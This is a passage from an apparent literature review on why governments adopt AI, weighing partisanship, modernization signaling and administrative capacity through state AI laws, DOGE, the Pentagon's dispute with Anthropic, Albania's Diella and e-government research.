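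Medicaid expansion is an extreme case, though, because the parties had fought national elections over the law that contained it. Public health better shows how ordinary policies become partisan. State vaccination mandates passed since 1980 spread among neighbors and among states with similar populations and economies, with no sign of party influence. When DellaVigna and Kim ran the same kind of model week by week on 76 policies against COVID-19, such as mask rules and school closures, party control was a strong predictor of adoption. Both sets of policies aimed to stop infection, but by the pandemic the parties had taken opposing sides on how to do so. A technology that both parties buy today could therefore become partisan quickly if one party made opposing it part of its identity.

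### Laws about AI

Several researchers have extended this research to AI in the most direct way, by counting the laws that states pass about it. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined the 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, and counted a state as an adopter if it enacted one. Of these bills, 27 became law. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to enact AI laws, but the difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The governor's party, the average ideology of legislators, the vote for Donald Trump and adoption by neighboring states made no significant difference. Higher unemployment and inflation both went with fewer AI laws, perhaps because lawmakers did not want to seem keen on automation when voters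 feared for their jobs.

The economic results are fragile. Twenty-seven enactments are few for a model with 15 explanatory variables. The model uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the inflation coefficient can reflect only differences between a handful of years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut short many legislative sessions, and the shorter sessions alone could have reduced the number of laws passed.

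The party difference is clearer in individual votes, at least on one kind of bill. Parinandi and colleagues collected more than 1,700 votes from 32 final roll calls and divided the bills into those that protect people from misuse of AI and those that mostly promote the industry. On the protective bills, a Republican's estimated probability of voting yes was 84%, compared with 99.8% for a Democrat. On the other bills, there was no consistent gap. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, and faster than votes on other subjects.

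The partisan pattern is stronger in later data on which states propose such laws. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) counts the bills introduced in each state, 385 in all by October 2025, with at least one in every state. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition. Many bills came from Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and from rich states with Democratic governors. Few came from Republican-leaning states, older and poorer states, or older states with Republican governors. But introducing a bill takes only a willing sponsor, and the count is higher for states whose legislators introduce many bills on every subject.

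State politics seems to have much less influence on whether AI bills pass than on whether they are proposed. In their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that a weak business environment and a workforce short of technical skills were the conditions most strongly associated with bills not passing. Rich, Democratic-leaning states also had many bills that did not pass, possibly because their technology companies resisted them. These results are from October 2025, when many bills were still under consideration, so some of the bills that had not passed were only delayed.

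Neither proposals nor laws measure how much AI a government uses. Most of these bills concern what companies do. Colorado, for example, forbids insurers to use algorithms that discriminate by race or sex, and Illinois restricts how employers use racial traits in automated hiring. Other laws set up committees or fund research. Bills that do concern government may limit what agencies can do, as with a 2022 Colorado bill on how they disclose their use of facial recognition. The dataset records such a law as an adoption even though it restrains the police. Agencies also rarely need a new law to buy software, because they can pay for it from existing budgets.

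Suppose one state has no AI laws and 40 agencies that use chatbots every day, and another has five AI laws and three such agencies. Counting laws to measure adoption would rank the second state far ahead. The error would not be random, since a party that dislikes regulating companies may well be keen on automating government offices. An earlier study found that states with Republican legislatures were quicker to take up e-government. In their follow-up, Denford and colleagues found that the AI bills most relevant to government adoption, those that set rules for government's own operations, had the best record, with 44 of 114 passed. They suspect that such bills meet little ideological resistance.

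### Three administrations and one direction

Federal agencies are a better test, because control of the presidency has changed twice since they began listing their uses of AI. President Trump required the lists in December 2020. President Biden's budget office kept them, and in 2024 it added safeguards for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the first day of his second term, but in April 2025 his budget office kept the lists, the chief AI officers appointed under Biden, and a shorter set of safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. All three administrations ordered agencies to use more AI, and agencies reported more of it under both parties.

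If ideology decided whether governments adopt AI, a change of president should have interrupted the growth in its use. This test is limited, because two of the three administrations were Trump's and the tools improved so fast that almost any government might have bought more of them. It still counts against the strong form of the theory, in which one party adopts AI and the other refuses.

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, is the best American example of ideology leading to AI use that would not otherwise have happened. Trump created it in January 2025, with Elon Musk as its most prominent figure, to cut staff, contracts and regulations. Some of its work, though, sped up existing plans. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies, had given a chatbot to 1,500 employees. Work on the chatbot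 had started earlier, and managers allied with DOGE brought forward its release.

Other uses came directly from the goal of a smaller state. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a tool that asked a language model which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts were "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. The tool gave the model only the opening pages of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. DOGE used AI because its political program needed thousands of quick judgments, not in response to a backlog, a vendor or a legislative order. Department employees reviewed the list, so the model did not cancel anything by itself, but it influenced which contractors faced a review.

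Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from building in partisan judgments, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the order's chief example. Contracts must let the government charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the rules. The order is plainly ideological, but it regulates the content of AI systems on the assumption that agencies will keep buying them. A later administration could reverse the definition of bias without changing the volume of purchases.

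### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went further and expelled one of its main suppliers. The department used Anthropic's Claude models for research and intelligence analysis, and Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir operates for the military. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what followed. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March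 3 he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

Two courts have since ruled on the department's measures under different legal provisions and reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the supply chain label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). She left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the department in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law.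 The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree because it has overturned three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

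Without waiting for the courts, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements by June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, officials described the move off Claude and the first wide deployments of other leading models adapted for military use (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, 정 (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude. It had aimed to finish by the end of August but took longer because so many of its systems contained the model. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026), but he has an interest in saying so because Palantir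 sells the platform that depended on Claude.

Anthropic, a leading supplier, lost its place in a bitter political dispute, but the department kept using AI and widened its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The dispute may change how the department uses AI more than it changes who supplies it. Anthropic's terms had ruled out two uses that matter a great deal to people's rights and safety. If the companies that replaced it accept any lawful use, the law and the department's own policy will be the main limits on what the models do. The seller's ideology also played a part here, and studies of government adoption usually leave that out. A hazard model includes the buyer's politics but treats the product as available to all on the same terms.

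### Whether, or which

Ideology can decide more than the details of AI adoption, depending on how broadly one defines what governments adopt. No recent administration has refused AI in general, but politics can decide whether a government adopts a particular use. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, when many other American cities with comparable crime and budgets used it. DOGE's contract program, by contrast, existed because of one political project. The more directly a system decides something that parties argue about, such as who gets a benefit or whom the police watch, the more the Medicaid pattern should apply. Adoption of AI for document summaries and meeting notes should look more like adoption of the laws that leaned neither way.

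Researchers could test ideology's influence with the method that DellaVigna and Kim applied to changes of government. They would need dated records of what state agencies bought, sorted by use. If ideology mainly affects what governments use AI for, a party that gains full control of a state government should hardly change the number of chatbot licenses, but within a few years it should change purchases of tools for surveillance, immigration enforcement or benefit-fraud detection. If it changes both, the case that ideology decides who adopts is stronger than the federal record suggests.

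### Regimes and surveillance

Comparing countries widens the range of ideology from two American parties to whole political systems. The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for three technologies: facial recognition, "smart city" platforms that combine sensors and cameras for public safety, and policing software that analyzes data to direct officers. At least 75 countries used one or more of them.

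Feldstein found AI surveillance in a larger share of liberal democracies (51%) than of countries with elections but weaker protections for rights (41%), autocracies that hold elections (41%) or closed autocracies (37%). Military spending was a better predictor of adoption, as 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets had the technology. Liberal democracies tend to be rich, so the differences between regimes may largely reflect wealth.

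The index has two weaknesses that affect this comparison. It records only whether a country has any such system, so China's national camera networks and one city's trial each count once. It also relies on public sources, which are much better in countries with a free press and open procurement records. Secretive governments probably have more surveillance than the index records, so the true gap between democracies and autocracies could be smaller or reversed. Feldstein's 2022 update raised the total to 97 of 179 countries, partly because it widened the definition to include social media monitoring.

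Regime type is more clearly linked to the choice of supplier. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Neither American exports of AI nor China's exports of other advanced technologies showed this political pattern. Need and ideology overlap here, because unrest is a need in the sense used in Beraja and colleagues' work on Chinese police purchases, while a regime's politics influences which events it treats as an emergency and from whom it is willing to buy technology in response.

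## The case that governments adopt AI to appear modern

A government may adopt AI even if it has no backlog to clear and no political program to carry out. Voters, investors and foreign lenders cannot easily tell whether a ministry works well, so they judge it partly by whether it looks like ministries that do. A ministry that wants their support has a reason to adopt whatever capable governments are adopting, and the announcement alone may win most of that support.

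### Why organizations adopt what they barely use

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that companies, schools and public agencies adopt many departments, programs and procedures because people accept them as the proper way to run an organization, whether or not anyone has checked the results. They call these shared beliefs "myths". Staff largely ignore many of these arrangements in their daily work, but having them gives an organization legitimacy, meaning that courts, funders and the public treat it as sound. Legitimacy brings in money and helps the organization survive. An organization without the expected arrangements looks negligent, even if it does its work well.

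"Institutionalized Organizations" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that techniques such as data processing "establish an organization as appropriate, rational, and modern", quite apart from whether they are efficient. Economic forecasts do something similar for companies. Perhaps nobody reads them, but they reassure investors, and managers whose plans fail can point to them as proof that they decided sensibly. An AI system could protect officials in the same way. When a case goes wrong, a fraud investigator can more easily defend having followed a risk score than a hunch.

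The expected arrangement often fits the work badly, though. Suppose a ministry announces that AI will screen every grant application, and the software turns out to misread handwritten forms. If the ministry withdraws the software, it has to admit a mistake in public, and if it follows the software's results, it gives grants to the wrong people. It can avoid both problems by letting the software score each application, letting the clerks decide as they always have, and reporting the number of applications "screened by AI". This is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan thought was stable because it lets an organization keep both its reputation and its working methods. It lasts only if nobody looks closely, so they expected such organizations to keep their goals vague and avoid inspection. Boards and funding agencies often help, since they also find it easier to accept a label than to check what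 lies behind it.

Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to adopt practices for the sake of appearance mainly where results are hard to judge. Anyone can inspect a car, but it is much harder to say what a school or a planning department has produced. They offered propositions for others to test but presented no data of their own.

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked why organizations in the same field grow more alike as each tries to improve itself. They described coercive, mimetic and normative processes, which Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) apply to government AI in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. Coercive pressure comes from laws, regulations and funding conditions. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate what seems to be best practice elsewhere, usually because nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure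 comes from the shared standards of a profession, as when a town's new IT director has the same training as other IT directors and brings in the same tools.

Only imitation comes close to modernization signaling. Coercive pressure is a form of mandate, and complying with a mandate is not evidence that a town wanted to look modern. The IT director may sincerely believe that the tools work. Even imitation can be a way of learning if the town first finds out whether the system shortened its neighbor's queues, but it becomes signaling when the town copies the system without checking.

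### Copying the look of a capable state

Development economists took up the idea to explain why decades of aid had done so little to improve administration in many poor countries. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the outward forms of successful institutions to hide that one's own do not function. The Solomon Islands, recovering from violence in the early 2000s, received a state-of-the-art courthouse that cost millions of dollars. Officials used it twice in its first year. Magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

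Mozambique's government rewrote its financial laws, installed an advanced information system for public money, and scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the measures that donors use. But it averaged a B on the indicators for laws and formal systems and a C on those for what officials actually did. Officials in the ministries complained that the new systems required skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

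Pritchett and colleagues also argue that leaders might settle for appearances because administrations improve so slowly. They used ratings of government effectiveness, rescaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it had started at 1, it had gained 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the average across three such ratings was 672 years. The ratings are subjective and the dates shouldn't be taken literally, but a minister who has to show a lender progress within three years can't do it by improving the administration at anything like this speed. A minister can introduce a new law or computer system in that time. Lenders encourage this choice when they reward governments for adopting best practice without checking whether anything works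 better. In a later book chapter, *Looking Like a State*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) call this the "seduction" of mimicry.

Critics who say governments adopt AI to appear modern do not object to all copying. A vaccine works everywhere, so a country that imports one gets the function as well as the form. Some AI tools are similar. A program that summarizes meeting notes will do about the same job for most governments that work in a well-supported language. But a program that ranks bidders for a road contract depends on local records, local law and officials who will accept a result they dislike.

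### Telling show from use

Signaling and need lead to different expectations about who adopts, what they buy and what happens next.

| | If governments want to look modern | If governments need the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they follow | Prestigious governments, whatever their problems | Governments with similar problems, or nobody |
| What comes first | Tools the public and the press can see | Tools for the office that is in trouble |
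| Timing | Near elections, summits, rankings and prizes | After performance drops |
| After the announcement | Little use, and the same staff doing the same work | Training, new procedures, changes in staffing |
| Evaluation | Officials avoid it or count activity | Officials want to know whether the queue is shorter |

Some of the evidence on need also suggests a wish to look modern. Chinese police changed their hiring after they bought facial recognition, as one would expect if they needed it, but managers at Italy's social security institute gave priority to services that the public sees.

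The gap between announcing AI and using it is the easiest prediction for researchers to measure, but also the easiest to misread, because staff shortages can produce the same gap as a wish to look modern. Suppose 100 governments announce an AI program, and within two years 60% of those that intend to use it do so, compared with 10% of those that only want the announcement. If 30 of the 100 reach routine use, then 40 intended to use the program and 60 did not, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 30. But if staff shortages mean that only 30% of governments that intend to use their programs do so, all 100 could have had that intention and the count would still be 30.

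The count alone can't distinguish a government that tried and failed from one that did not try. Other records can, because a government that tried will have ordered training, paid someone to clean up its data and missed a few deadlines, rather than just issuing a press release. Evaluation is also a useful clue, since a government that means to use a system has good reason to find out whether it works.

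### The e-government record

E-government, the delivery of public information and services online, is the closest precedent with systematic data on motives. Jun and Weare (2011), in *Institutional Motivations in the Adoption of Innovations*, measured how broad a range of online innovations American municipalities adopted between 1994 and 2003, and how early they did so. They tested three possible motives: improving efficiency, managing politics inside the bureaucracy and demands from outside it, and gaining legitimacy among peer organizations. Outward-facing motives appeared to have more influence than internal factors such as bureaucratic politics.

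Meijer, Rodríguez Bolívar and Gil-Garcia's review *From E-Government to Digital Era Governance and Beyond* (2018) interprets Jun and Weare's result as evidence that e-government spread mostly because governments wanted to meet outside expectations of a high-tech state. That goes too far, because outward-facing motives include responding to residents and local businesses as well as impressing other cities. Jun and Weare drew the hopeful conclusion that e-government might make local governments more responsive to outsiders in the long run. Websites are also public, so outside opinion probably counts for more in a decision to build one than in a decision to buy mail-sorting software. The result therefore probably applies better to government chatbots than to AI used internally.

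The findings of an earlier paper on California also fit more than one motive. Weare, Musso and Hale (1999) examined 454 cities and found that a city was more likely to have a website if it was large, had more resources and registered voters, and had a greater concentration of wealthy and educated residents. Councils may have wanted to impress those residents. But they were also the people most likely to have internet at home in the 1990s, so a council that only wanted people to use its website would have behaved the same way.

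Research on developing countries has relied more on what governments say about themselves. In *E-government adoption in Oman*, Al-Mamari, Corbitt and Oyaro Gekara (2013) analyzed research and official documents on the motives for e-government in 70 developing countries and then interviewed people in Oman. They concluded that Oman's motives resembled those of the other countries. The country adopted e-government partly to conform to international standards, under all three of the pressures DiMaggio and Powell described, and partly to improve public services and the quality of information that agencies share. It also wanted to change its economy before its oil reserves ran out.

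The study by Al-Mamari and colleagues is good evidence that officials see no contradiction between wanting to look modern and wanting to solve a problem, but weaker evidence of how much each motive mattered. They sorted the motives into categories taken from institutional theory and from models of service and information quality, so they were likely to find some motives of each sort. Official documents also tend to mention international standards because international organizations read them.

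Evidence from American governors does not depend on anyone's stated reasons. Ahn and Berardino, in *The Adoption of Web 2.0 by the State Government*, examined which states put social media such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter on their official web portals. Newly elected governors and those with low approval ratings favored social media, while incumbents and popular governors tended to avoid it. Ahn and Berardino argue that social media let governors reach voters directly but also let voters respond on a platform the state did not control, a risk that popular governors had little reason to take.

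The tools were free and easy to run, so a lack of money or technical staff could not have stopped many states from adopting them. Political motives should therefore be easier to see in this case, and the same may be true of the cheap chatbots that governments have taken up since 2023. Adoption by new governors could also have a more routine explanation, since they usually redesign the official website anyway and use whatever is current that year. This would not explain adoption by unpopular incumbents.

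In *The evolution of e-government among municipalities*, Moon (2002) found from a national survey in 2000 that many American municipalities had adopted e-government but had yet to see the savings and staff reductions that its promoters had promised. Most of these websites were only a few years old, so the shortfall could have arisen as easily because they were new as because governments had adopted them for show.

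Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester produced the most quoted figures on the failure of e-government projects. In 2003 he estimated that 35% of those in developing countries were total failures, which governments abandoned at once or never finished. Another 50% were partial failures, which missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects, and 15% were successes. The estimates rest on case reports and expert judgment. Nobody had a full list of projects to sample at random, and people write up disasters and showpieces more readily than ordinary projects, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

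Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of motive. Heeks blamed the gap between a system's design and the conditions in the office that received it, which might lack the records, skills or habits the designers assumed. Projects also fail at similar rates where nobody is trying to impress a lender. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, surveyed American IT managers, who reported that they had canceled 31% of their software projects, finished 53% late, over budget or with parts missing, and completed only 16% as planned. The survey's definitions differ from Heeks's, and critics have attacked its methods. Still, given the similar results, an 85% failure rate is not proof that governments never meant their projects to work.

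There is some evidence that using technology makes government look better to the public. In one study that Meijer and colleagues review, people who dealt with US federal agencies online were more confident about an agency's future performance, but no more satisfied with the interaction itself. Meijer and colleagues draw the "rather cynical" lesson that technology is often more a symbol of rational government than a tool for improving its dealings with people. Yet they also describe research in which public employees who used more technology reported less red tape, which suggests that technology also changed work inside government.

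### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is the best-known case of a government giving AI a title. It began in early 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find and request official documents on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet, responsible for public procurement. He promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption and said that decisions on them would gradually move from the ministries to Diella. A week later the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, addressed parliament by video while the opposition protested.

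The legal change was much smaller than the announcement. Diella did not become a minister in the constitutional sense. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, and so answerable for what it does. A human also held the anti-corruption brief. Albanian Daily News' *Albania to Establish Ministry of Public Administration Next Week, Rama Says* (2026) reported in October that Adea Pirdeni was serving as minister of state for public administration and anti-corruption and was due to lead a full ministry. Diella's documented work is the routine chatbot work it was doing before it had a title. Officials credited it in 2025 with helping to issue about 36,600 documents. The promised transfer of tender decisions is much harder to trace. The government could settle the matter by listing the contracts that Diella has decided and explaining how.

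At Diella's first anniversary, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of an international network of investigative journalists, adds that the inquiry concerns alleged cooperation with a criminal group. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for the diversion of public money. These are allegations, and an inquiry into the agency's contracts does not establish why Rama promoted its chatbot. Eight days after the anniversary reports, he presented Albania at the United Nations General Assembly as the first country to take such a step. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said there that Diella's purpose was to make public services more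 accessible and the state more accountable, which is easier to achieve than tenders without corruption.

Diella fits most of the predictions about signaling. It has a face and a voice, it appeared at the start of a new term, and it received its title long before its powers. The European Union is a clear audience, since Rama's government wants to join by 2030 and corruption is one of the main obstacles. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama said that technology allows countries like Albania to make great leaps.

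But need is also a plausible explanation. Pritchett and colleagues list Albania among the 30 countries with the worst corruption scores and found no improvement in its score since 1985. Albania made electronic bidding compulsory for nearly all public contracts in 2009, a reform that won international praise, but 16 years later its prime minister, Edi Rama, still thought tenders corrupt enough to need an incorruptible minister. Software that compared bids consistently might reduce that corruption. Need explains why Rama chose procurement, but not why he put the software in the cabinet.

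Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to seek legitimacy by conforming, and thought that those which innovate in their structure lose legitimacy. Rama's case fits this theory poorly, because he gained attention by appointing an AI minister before any other government had. Modernization signaling therefore covers two kinds of behavior that should spread differently. A government that wants to fit in will adopt once the peers it admires have, so it becomes more likely to adopt as the number of adopters grows. A government that wants to stand out gains most by adopting first, and the second country to appoint an AI minister would get much less attention. A hazard model with a single term for earlier adopters would average the two effects and might find none.

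### Abu Dhabi's targets

Governments can also signal modernity through the numbers they announce. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, published a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 with a budget of 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion. The strategy aimed to automate 100% of government processes, introduce more than 200 AI tools, and make Abu Dhabi's government the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027.

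The "world's first" claim is aimed at investors and rival governments. The budget suggests more than a wish to look modern, because a government that wanted only the headline could have spent much less. The target also has a number and a date, so people can check it, whereas Meyer and Rowan expected organizations that depend on appearances to keep their goals vague. But if the government itself decides what counts as a process and when it counts as automated, it can reach 100% without changing much of what its staff do. An outside audit of a random sample of services, comparing how long each took before and after, would be far more informative than the percentage.

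### When show becomes substance

Defenders of governments that announce AI with fanfare can reply that looking modern and working better are compatible aims. Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, studied why American hospitals adopted total quality management, a method for continually improving how work is done. They found that the wish to perform better and the wish to look good went together. Early adopters tended to see a chance to gain in both performance and reputation, while later ones were more concerned about losing either. An older account, which began with research on civil service reform in American cities, held that early adopters want results and late adopters want to look proper.

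If the hospital result also holds for AI, evidence that a ministry cared about its image does not show that it was indifferent to results. The evidence from Oman suggests the same. This also weakens the argument that governments that copy their peers do so for show, because a government that copies a prestigious neighbor may expect both a better service and a better reputation. Hospitals, however, can count infections and deaths, and patients and insurers can often go elsewhere. A public office with no such measure and no competitor can gain a good reputation without performing well, so the hospital result probably overstates how closely reputation and performance are linked in government.

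Motives at the time of purchase also need not decide what happens later. Meyer and Rowan observed that staff who have to keep up a public commitment often work hard behind the scenes to make it come true, and they declined to say whether organizations that adopt practices for appearances are less effective in the long run. An announcement can also give people a stake in the system. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that formally adopted a data-based method of setting budgets while long-serving staff went on allocating money as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who knew the new method. They believed in it, and as they gained influence and the older staff left, the agency began to use it.

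This is one agency, and cases of the opposite are easy to find. But it shows that a system bought for show won't get real use unless someone inside the organization can run it and wants to. Diella could follow the same path if Albania gave its team good tender data and the authority to publish the chatbot's rankings next to the officials' decisions. A government that buys AI for the announcement and employs nobody who understands it is more likely to end up with something like the courthouse in the Solomon Islands.

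## The case that capacity and orders from above matter more than motive

The rival view is that motive can't explain why some governments adopt AI years before others, because nearly every government has at least one motive, whether need, ideology or the wish to look modern. On this view, early adopters are the governments with the staff, data and organization to run the technology, or those whose superiors ordered them to adopt it.

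Suppose 95 of 100 governments want an AI system and 40% of those can run one, so 38 adopt it. If the other five also wanted one, adoption would rise only to 40. If the share able to run one doubled, adoption would rise to 76. In this example, governments must want the system to adopt it, but knowing which ones want it hardly helps predict which will adopt it, because nearly all of them want it. The argument depends on almost every government wanting the system, which is more plausible for software that summarizes documents than for facial recognition, which San Francisco banned.

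Many agencies want to save money, but this motive is often weak. A paper from Harvard's Ash Center describes a hypothetical automation project that would save the Social Security Administration $10 million a year. That is about three cents per American, so hardly any citizen would insist on it or even notice. The five hundred receptionists who could lose their jobs, advocates for elderly claimants and the landlord of the receptionists' building would have strong reasons to resist. An agency in this position will probably automate only if its own specialists push for it or a superior orders it.

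### How American states went online

E-government is a good test of this view because researchers could score every US state's websites and compare the scores with measures of demand, money, party and administration. In *Innovating in Digital Government in the American States*, McNeal, Tolbert and colleagues (2003) measured the percentage of each state's government websites that offered online services in 2000. The percentage was higher in states with more professional legislatures and, to a lesser extent, in states with stronger professional networks, through which officials in different states exchange ideas. It was also higher in states with Republican legislatures, which McNeal and colleagues attribute to an interest in efficiency.

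Citizen demand did not explain the differences. The leading states had fewer households with internet access and made less use of ballot initiatives. McNeal and colleagues conclude that e-government is what the political scientist Theodore Lowi called "constituent policy", which officials and legislators settle among themselves while the public pays little attention. They expected other administrative reforms that voters ignore to spread the same way. AI for sorting a ministry's mail would fit that description, but AI for policing probably would not.

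Tolbert, Mossberger and McNeal (2008), in *Institutions, Policy Innovation, and E-Government in the American States*, followed the states from 2000 to 2004 because a single year of data can't show whether the same states stay ahead. They used yearly scores from Darrell West of Brown University, whose team checked more than 1,500 state websites each time for features such as online services, privacy policies and access for disabled people. The share of sites with services that people could complete entirely online rose from 22% to 56%.

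The leading states changed quickly. Tennessee rose from the bottom half in 2000 to first in 2004, while Minnesota fell from second to 34th. Tolbert and colleagues suggest that some states fell because they had bought up-to-date systems just before 2000 and were unlikely to pay for new ones by 2004.

They then tested which characteristics went with high scores over the whole period, in four versions of the same model.

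| Characteristic of the state | Link with a higher website score, 2000–2004 |
|---|---|
| Working arrangements for IT, such as a technology board, a chief information officer with real authority and shared purchasing systems | Positive in all four versions |
| Legislative committees on IT | Positive, but significant only at the lenient 10% level, and in three versions |
| A separate state department for IT | None |
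| A professional legislature | Strong in two versions, weaker in the third, not significant in the fourth |
| State revenue per person | None |
| Share of adults with a degree | Positive in both versions that include it |
| Share of households online | Negative, and significant in three versions |

The result for IT arrangements is the best evidence in this literature that capacity matters, but it does not hold for every kind of capacity. A separate IT department, the kind easiest for an outsider to see, made no difference. Pritchett and colleagues would expect this, since a government can set up a department without giving it anything useful to do.

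The evidence on legislatures is weaker. The coefficient on legislative professionalism is above 10 when the model includes state revenue, but falls to about 5 when it includes the size of the state's economy instead. Large states tend to have both big economies and full-time legislatures, and 47 states over five years are too few to separate their effects.

Party mattered little. Tolbert and colleagues' estimate implies that lowering the Democrats' share of legislative seats by 20 percentage points would raise the score by about 0.8 points, while scores in 2004 ranged from 26 to 57.

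Neither income nor education explained the states' scores in 2000, but over the full period states with larger economies and more graduates scored higher. Household income is an unreliable predictor, since its coefficient is positive in one version of the model and negative in another. State government revenue made no difference, but the Congressional Research Service's *State E-Government Strategies* summarizes research by students who visited six states and identified funding as an important factor. Both findings can be true, because a state's total revenue also pays for schools, prisons and roads and gives little indication of what its IT office receives.

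### Modernization or capacity

Tolbert and colleagues also tested which states had built these IT arrangements. One strong predictor was how far a state had carried out eleven "reinventing government" management reforms by 1994. Vice President Al Gore had promoted e-government at the federal level as part of the same movement. The reforms were scored six years before the first websites were, so the websites cannot have caused the reforms.

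Reforming states may have adopted e-government because they wanted to look up to date, just as they had adopted other management fashions of the 1990s. Or the reforms may have made e-government easier to adopt by giving them better managers, clearer lines of authority and some experience of changing how offices work.

The two readings imply different results for a reforming state that never built the IT arrangements. If the state mainly wanted to look modern, it should still have a good website, because that is the part outsiders see. If reform helps only by building capacity, its website should be no better than average. Tolbert and colleagues could have tested this by adding the reform score to their model of website quality, but they used the score only to explain the IT arrangements, so their study cannot settle the question.

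Capacity can also result from earlier motives. States with more Republican legislators had built more of the IT arrangements, so party politics in one decade could appear in the data as administrative capacity in the next. Even when capacity predicts adoption, that capacity may come from an earlier political choice.

Yun and Opheim (2010), in *Building on Success*, studied online services and online political participation separately over the first seven years of the century. They found that each state built on what it already had online. States adopted more if their leaders took part in professional networks or their governors had strong formal powers. They conclude that e-government spread by emulation, as uncontroversial policies usually do. The finding on governors supports the idea that orders from above matter, even within a single state. The finding on networks fits more than one explanation,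 because officials who meet their counterparts at conferences may adopt a system after learning how to run one or after learning that other states have one.

*A Study of the Adoption of Digital Government Technology* (2006), an Auburn University dissertation, instead found a significant correlation between adoption and the professionalism of a state's administration, and only a limited one with the usual social and political factors, including legislative professionalism. States that scored high on Walker's 1969 index of innovativeness also adopted more digital government. Gray had shown that a state's leadership on one law is a poor predictor of its leadership on the next, so a link across more than thirty years suggests that a general ability to innovate may matter more for administrative projects than for laws.

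### Passing a law and running a system

DellaVigna and Kim present the strongest objection to the capacity view. Across 602 state laws, they found that larger and richer states were hardly more likely to pass a law first. If staff and money matter so much, the states with the most of both should lead.

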